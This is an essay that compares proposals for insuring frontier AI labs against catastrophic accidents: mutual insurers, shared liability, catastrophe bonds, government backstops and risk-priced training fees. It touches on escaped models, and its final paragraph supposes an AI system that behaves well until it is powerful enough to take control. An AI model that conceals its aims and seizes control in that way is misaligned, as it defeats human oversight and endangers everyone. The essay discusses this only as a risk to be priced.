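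Trout proposes that the labs form a mutual insurer with their own money at stake. It would enforce standards, put incidents through peer review and pool safety research. The peer review addresses a problem with settlements, which is that other labs may learn nothing from them. The mutual has a reason to investigate what caused each accident because it would have to pay for future ones.

The nuclear utilities could do this more easily because they mostly didn't compete for customers. The labs do compete, and there are only a handful of them. Trout replies that the mutual would be independent enough, since no single policyholder would control its board. That addresses the danger of one dominant lab, but not the danger that all of the labs would want low premiums and undemanding standards.

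Trout's requirement that insurers have a high financial rating would help keep premiums from falling too low. But a rating measures whether an insurer can pay its claims, and a mutual with plenty of capital could still have weak safety rules.

Competitors have formed successful mutuals before. Shipowners' mutual clubs cover third-party liability for more than 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. But these clubs have many members, so one shipowner matters much less to its club than one lab would to a mutual of five.

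The money at stake might not create much peer pressure either. Suppose five labs share losses equally and one of them causes a $2 billion accident. Each would pay $400 million, a little over two days of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If a given lab has a 1% chance of such an accident each year, each of its rivals would expect to pay an average of $4 million a year for it. For peer pressure to work, the labs would also have to care about their shared reputation, or the mutual would need the power to refuse a lab the cover it is legally required to have.

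Antitrust law limits that power. Trout points out that the McCarran-Ferguson Act exempts insurers from much of federal antitrust law, but the exemption doesn't cover boycotts, so the mutual couldn't arbitrarily keep a lab out. It could presumably turn down a lab for failing a published safety standard. The lab might respond that its competitors had written the standard to slow it down, and the mutual would then need good evidence that the standard prevented accidents.

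Another worry is that insurers would press courts and legislators to narrow the labs' liability. Trout has three replies. Lawyers for injured people balance insurers' lawyers within bar associations. Courts in many places award larger damages when they know the defendant is insured. And a study of the major American liability reforms of the 1970s and 1980s found surprisingly little sign that the insurance lobby had much influence.

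The study is the best of these replies, but it concerns an industry whose companies don't usually own their insurers. A mutual owned by the labs would have much the same interests as they do, and the labs can already afford plenty of lobbyists.

Private oversight could also crowd out public oversight. If an insurer employs the experts and inspects the labs, the government may never learn to do so itself. Trout cites the writer Anton Leicht for this concern and calls it "very warranted". He replies that private and public oversight can support each other, because the threat of government action keeps private regulators honest and insurers can try out standards that governments later adopt.

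The reply depends on a credible threat, but a government that has let its own expertise decline can't easily tell when the private insurer is failing, let alone take over from it. In The Star's *What if AI goes rogue?* (2025), AIUC's Kvist said that governments should play a key role in regulating larger-scale risks, such as AI's ability to create bioweapons. That is hard to reconcile with Trout's later suggestion that society could outsource most of the job.

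### Verifiers, insurers and shared liability

Lawmakers who favour private oversight have so far mostly turned to licensed inspectors. Weil (2026), a legal scholar, reviewed their efforts as of late July in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives, would make the largest labs hire licensed "independent verification organisations" to audit how they manage risk. Connecticut has enacted a pilot programme with up to five such verifiers, and Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea. A California bill that would have given certified developers protection against lawsuits failed. Weil mentions no law or bill that would make labs carry insurance, though he thinks a simple amendment could add this requirement to the FRONTIER Act.

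Weil objects to verifiers because the labs would choose and pay them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies depended on the companies whose securities they rated, and competition for that business made them lenient. Defenders of verifiers point to Underwriters Laboratories, a respected private body that tests products for manufacturers. Weil replies that when it began in 1894, it was backed by fire insurers, who lost money if it was wrong. Manufacturers pay it today, but their customers want strict tests because they are usually the people a faulty product would hurt. Much of the harm from frontier AI would fall on people who aren't the lab's customers.

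He would therefore replace the verifier with an insurer. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay, without having to judge which models were safe. Policies would run for a year, and starting a frontier training run or deciding to release a model's weights would trigger a new assessment.

Weil's proposal is close to Trout's, but it relies on competition between insurers, while Trout wants a single insurer. With competition, labs could shop for a lenient insurer just as they could for a lenient verifier. Weil answers that a lenient insurer pays for its mistakes. That works if accidents are frequent enough that the insurer has to pay claims before it wins the market. If they aren't, Trout expects the outcome he describes in his worse mandate. Weil concedes that premiums probably won't reflect extreme catastrophes, because insurers couldn't pay for those either.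 For such risks, he wants insurers to disclose their assessments and public authorities to keep watch. He adds that better containment and security reduce both small and large accidents.

Weil suggests something like the nuclear industry's retrospective premiums for losses too large for any policy to cover. Friedman (2025) worked out a version of this in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*. If a lab caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the other labs would cover the rest in proportion to how risky each was. For example, if the damage were $100 billion and the lab at fault could pay only $10 billion, a lab responsible for a third of the others' total risk would owe $30 billion of the remaining $90 billion.

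Friedman thinks labs facing such bills would voluntarily monitor each other, share safety tools and perhaps form mutuals. He would write an exemption into the law to settle any antitrust doubts. To limit moral hazard, he would normally make the other labs pay only after the responsible lab had run out of money, but would allow exceptions if its collapse would make the public less safe.

The sums are large enough to get a lab's attention, while the $400 million in a five-member mutual might not be. But the formula Friedman suggests would estimate riskiness from computing power, model size and AI revenue, none of which measures how careful a lab is. A lab that doubled its safety spending would owe as much for a rival's accident as before. Labs would also need a way to inspect one another, which Friedman leaves them to negotiate.

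A mandate could be combined with shared liability, as Price-Anderson does for reactors. In *Reinsuring AI*, Stetler (2025) also borrows from the nuclear model and proposes compulsory insurance for frontier developers, an industry pool and federal reinsurance. Stetler's pool would cover recurring losses short of catastrophe, and the federal government would cover extreme ones. But Trout wants the labs' joint insurer to concentrate on catastrophes, because he thinks labs are most careless about them.

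## Whether an AI catastrophe can be priced and paid for

Any insurer of the labs, whether a mutual or a pool, would have to estimate how likely a catastrophe is and have enough money to pay for one. An insurer could estimate the likelihood well and still have far too little money to pay.

### What insurers have priced before

Trout looked at how insurers priced four other kinds of catastrophe. For cyber insurance, he mostly used the loss ratio, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims. A ratio above 90% suggests that insurers charged too little or received more claims than they expected.

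In 2017 the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks spread through computers around the world. WannaCry cost insurers about $60 million and NotPetya about $3 billion, yet the cyber insurance industry's loss ratio fell to 32.4% that year. Premiums stayed level for the next two years. Among the specialist insurers that write the largest and most complicated cyber policies, only the worst-hit 5% or so paid out more than they collected, and they typically recovered within a year or two.

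Trout concludes that cyber insurers priced these attacks fairly well, but NotPetya is a doubtful example. The drug company Merck made one of the largest claims, about $1.4 billion, under its property insurance. The cyber figures look good partly because other insurers paid. Cyber loss ratios did jump in 2020 and 2021. Trout blames the pandemic, saying criminals took advantage of the sudden move to working from home. That can't be the whole explanation, since Schwarcz and Wolff date the surge in ransomware claims from 2019.

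Life insurers came through COVID-19 fairly well because they already had models of pandemics and European rules made them hold capital in case of one. Business-interruption insurers, which replace a company's income when it has to close, took heavy losses. They hadn't foreseen long lockdowns, and many believed their policies excluded pandemics until courts ruled against them.

Before September 11, 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge, even after attacks that had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The September 11 attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, then the largest loss in insurance history, and insurers rushed to exclude terrorism or raise their prices. O'Hare Airport in Chicago ended up paying more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover.

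Nuclear power is the best example in insurers' favor. In 1981 Chernick and colleagues calculated that nuclear insurers' premiums implied about one serious accident per 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The latest official estimate at the time, from the 1975 Rasmussen Report, was one in 20,000. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1992 review of actual incidents produced results closer to the insurers' figure.

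This is impressive, but it doesn't prove that insurers can foresee rare accidents. They may have set those premiums after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. A premium also has to cover expenses, profit and a margin for uncertainty, so the implied accident rate would be too high unless the researchers corrected for them. And the figure fits only the industry's early decades. With today's 95 reactors, one accident in 400 reactor-years would mean one about every four years, but American power plants have had none since 1979.

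### Recognised and unforeseen risks

Trout concludes that insurers price the risks they recognise fairly well, even with little data, but do badly with risks they never considered. He adds that governments and financial markets didn't foresee September 11 or the long lockdowns either.

This distinction is harder to apply in advance. Insurers knew about pandemics in 2019, but those selling business-interruption cover did not foresee the chain of events leading from a virus to government closures to claims on their own policies. Labs, insurers and legislators already talk about AI-assisted bioweapons and escaped models, so these count as recognised risks, but an insurer could still fail to foresee how one of them would lead to a claim.

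Policy limits also protected the insurers that did well. Nuclear insurers capped what they would pay, and cyber insurers capped their policies and excluded many catastrophes, as Trout acknowledges. Because they priced only the first part of a disaster's losses, their profits are not evidence that they could have priced the rest.

AI also changes much faster than reactors do. The 1992 review came eleven years after the estimate it supported, when many of the same plants were still running. A lab may replace its best model several times a year, so an insurer would rarely find out whether its estimate for one model was right before the lab released the next one.

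Judging by the prices they quoted to Trout, insurers would deal with this by charging high premiums. Suppose an insurer charges 8% of the policy limit each year and expects to pay out half its premiums in claims. That price implies an accident that uses up the whole policy once every 25 years at one lab, or once every five years across five labs. For the hypothetical lab with a 1% chance of disaster each year, the premium would be eight times the expected loss.

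Insurers can also look for risks they have missed. In the 1990s, publicity about the millennium bug led them to exclude the losses and press customers to fix their old software. Carpenter and colleagues, whom Trout cites, would make scenario exercises mandatory, so that insurers work out which policies they would have to pay out on in an imagined disaster. Trout and colleagues want bodies such as Britain's insurance regulator and the US Federal Insurance Office to commission scenarios for AI. These exercises wouldn't help with a disaster nobody has imagined, but one could have caught the business-interruption problem, because somebody would have had to read the policies with a lockdown in mind.

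### How much cover insurers will sell

American property and liability insurers have a combined surplus (assets minus liabilities) of about $1.1 trillion. That could pay for a $100 billion AI accident several times over, but it also backs policies covering $30–45 trillion of other possible losses, by Trout's rough estimate. Insurers therefore limit what they risk on any one event, and he expects them to sell a lab not much more than $500 million of catastrophic cover.

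An AI accident could also trigger claims on many policies at once. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind over 80% of deployments, so one fault could hurt thousands of insured businesses on the same day. Most insurers haven't priced this risk. Their cyber, professional and general liability policies often cover AI losses only because the wording doesn't mention AI, which the industry calls "silent" cover. Insurers are now adding exclusions, and Trout and colleagues recommend that, for now, they exclude losses caused by failures at a customer's model supplier.

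Exclusions leave businesses with less protection, but they do more damage if insurers add them in a panic. After September 11, lenders required terrorism cover that was suddenly hard to get, which stopped flights and major construction projects. Trout and colleagues put the cost of the attacks at about $150 billion at today's prices, of which deaths and destroyed property made up only $56 billion. They attribute most of the total to fear, which changed how people spent their money. Even an unlimited liability policy wouldn't cover much of the losses caused by fear, since courts rarely make a defendant compensate the public for a general loss of confidence.

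When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on October 26, 2026, it warned investors that one insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe AI incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). It also said that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026).

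Companies list almost every conceivable danger in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely. It is better evidence about insurance, because Anthropic has had to buy it. Sellers (2026) adds in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that the company's insurance didn't fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The settlement resolved an ordinary legal dispute and cost less than the policy limit in Trout's better mandate.

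### What $2 billion of cover would change

Suppose the hypothetical lab with $10 billion of its own buys the $2 billion policy that Trout's better mandate would require. If its $100 billion accident happens, the insurer pays $2 billion, the lab loses its $10 billion and the victims go without the other $88 billion. The lab is as judgment-proof as before, because it would have lost the same $10 billion without the policy.

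The $200 million safety measure, which halves the chance of the accident, would still save the lab only an expected $50 million a year. It would also save the insurer $10 million, which the insurer could pass on as a discount. The lab would then gain at most $60 million by spending $200 million, so it would still refuse. Insurance would change its decision only about a measure costing between $50 million and $60 million. Even at the high prices insurers quoted, a $40 million discount would raise the lab's gain to only $90 million.

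The policy weakens the lab's incentive to prevent smaller accidents. A lab that would otherwise pay for a $2 billion accident itself might pay only a deductible. Weil would prefer a policy that starts paying only after the lab has used up its own money. This would avoid the problem, but the insurer would then have no money at stake in smaller accidents.

Any gain from $2 billion of cover has to come from the insurer's inspections and requirements, or from getting the labs to cooperate. The cost of a precaution is less of an obstacle when the insurer requires it, because the insurer doesn't pay for it. A joint underwriting association could demand the $200 million measure to save itself $10 million a year. A mutual might not, because the labs that would pay for the measure also own the mutual. This is a reason to prefer the association, which Trout ranks second.

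Some labs are now much richer than the hypothetical one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, enough to pay for the whole $100 billion accident, but had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. In 2025, Trout wasn't sure Anthropic could survive a $20 billion liability.

Lawmakers also cannot count on insurers to offer higher maximum cover as they gain experience. American Nuclear Insurers has become confident enough to keep more of its risk instead of passing it to other insurers, but Trout notes that its maximum cover, adjusted for inflation, has barely risen since 1957.

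### Catastrophe bonds and a government backstop

Reti and Weil propose raising more money from investors through catastrophe bonds. The money investors pay for a bond is set aside. If no catastrophe happens before the bond expires, they get it back, plus a high rate of interest. If one does, the money pays for the damage. A $500 million bond therefore guarantees that $500 million is available, whereas a company that promised to pay might be bankrupt by then.

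The price of a bond could also serve as a public estimate of the danger. If investors want an extra 3% a year to hold one lab's bond and only 1% to hold a rival's, they presumably think the first lab is riskier. Trout and colleagues doubt this would work well, because labs know far more about their models than investors do, and someone would still have to assess the risk before anyone could sell the bond. The bonds are also expensive, and in the cyber market they supply only about 0.5% of the cover.

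Trout and colleagues, like Allen at CSIS, suggest a government backstop for losses too large for private money to cover. Insurers and labs would pay first, as nuclear operators do, and the government would cover the excess. Since the government would probably have to help after a disaster anyway, Trout and colleagues want it to settle the terms beforehand and get something in return, such as premiums or better security. The government could also give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of whether models help people build weapons, which no private tester could produce.

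A badly designed backstop could make labs less careful. The federal programme for terrorism insurance is a straight subsidy, and Trout and colleagues cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. The government charged nuclear plants for its cover, but set the fee by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by fixed rates. In 2024, Trout objected that an operator could lower such a fee only by designing a less powerful plant.

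### Charging labs in advance

His alternative was an AI Disaster Insurance Program. The government would promise to pay for disasters too large for private insurers, and labs would have to pay for that promise according to the risk. The scheme has five steps:

1. Every developer that trains a model with more than a set amount of computing has to take part. The government adjusts the amount for improvements in algorithms.
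2. An agency such as the Department of Homeland Security estimates how much harm various disasters would do.
3. Every year or so, the government asks experts how likely each disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of computing. Labs have to answer too if they want to train a new frontier model.
4. The government uses the answers to set a fee for each training run, and keeps the scale fixed until the next survey.
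5. Some of the money goes to safety research that the labs help choose.

If the experts put the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at one in 1,000, for example, the natural fee would be $1 billion.

Labs would have an obvious reason to understate the danger, and independent experts might not bother to think hard. Trout would therefore pay respondents by the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how many of the others will give each answer. An answer earns points if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

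score of an answer = log (actual share ÷ predicted share)

The predicted share is the geometric average of everyone's predictions. Suppose the predicted share of respondents who say a disaster has more than a 1% chance of happening is 20%, and 30% actually say so. Those 30% each earn log(30/20), or about 0.41 points. The predicted share for the other answer was 80%, but 70% gave it, so they each get log(70/80), or about −0.13. Respondents can also earn points for predicting accurately.

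The method encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who privately believes the danger is high will expect more people to share that belief than the average respondent does, so they will expect to earn the most points by reporting it. This works only if respondents expect most others to be honest, so Trout wants independent experts to far outnumber the labs.

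A lab might still lie, since the reward would have to be enormous to matter next to a billion-dollar fee. Trout suggests either paying that much or ignoring a lab's own answers when setting its fee. But if a lab's answers affect only its rivals' fees, it has a reason to exaggerate the danger. This would make it harder for the labs to agree on low estimates, though it would bias their answers upward instead. He would also fine labs heavily for collusion and reward whistleblowers. He would forbid participants to survey the experts just before the official survey, because the method fails if people already know what everyone will say. That would be hard to prevent, since AI researchers often publish their estimates of the risk of catastrophe.

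The scoring also rewards honest opinions whether or not they are correct, and experts who all make the same mistake lose nothing by it. If the experts disagree widely, the fee depends on how the government combines their answers. For a disaster as costly as the coronavirus pandemic, at $16 trillion, the fee would be $1.6 billion if the chance were one in 10,000 and $160 billion if it were one in 100.

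Basing the fee on computing power brings back part of the problem with the nuclear fees. A lab can lower its fee by training a smaller model, but taking more care with a model of the same size lowers the fee only if the government sets fees lab by lab or the experts lower their estimates for the whole industry.

The research fund would help the labs bring those industry-wide estimates down. Labs would give money to the projects they liked, and the government would add to it using a formula called quadratic financing, which favours projects with many backers. The formula takes the square root of each contribution, adds the roots together and squares the sum to get the project's total funding. A project that received $4 million from one lab would get nothing from the government, while one that received $1 million from each of four labs would get another $12 million, for a total of $16 million.

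Labs could abuse this formula. Five labs could agree to each put $1 million into the favourite project of every lab in the group, and each would then get $25 million of research for $5 million. Trout says the fund would need defences against such deals and against one contributor posing as several.

He also admits that both methods need more testing. The studies he cites agreed with the theory, but the one on the truth serum appeared in a marketing journal, and its setting was very different from one where respondents have billions of dollars at stake. By 2025, Trout was suggesting prediction markets as another way for the government to set its premiums, and he thought those needed considerable work too.

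### Extinction

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic also told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". If an accident killed everyone, nobody would be left to pay compensation or receive it. A government backstop would be useless because, as Trout points out, governments are also judgment-proof against extinction.

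He still thinks a fee could deter labs, because they would pay it before training a model, whether or not anything went wrong. It would work like a pollution tax. If the fee reflected the full expected damage, the hypothetical lab would buy the $200 million safety measure even though it could never pay for the accident, as long as the experts noticed the improvement.

Setting the fee for the risk of extinction would be much harder. American government agencies value preventing one death at roughly $13 million. At that rate, preventing the deaths of eight billion people would be worth about $100,000 trillion, and the fee for a one-in-a-million chance of causing them would be about $100 billion. A fee that high would stop most training runs, so the government would probably choose a lower one. Its choice would depend more on politics than on the survey.

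Trout has a more modest argument that also applies to ordinary insurance. If the risk of catastrophes that insurers can cover tends to rise and fall with the risk of extinction, preventing the smaller disasters should make extinction less likely. This is plausible for a danger such as poor security, which could lead to accidents of any size. It is less plausible for an AI system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to take control, because such a system might not cause any smaller accidents first.
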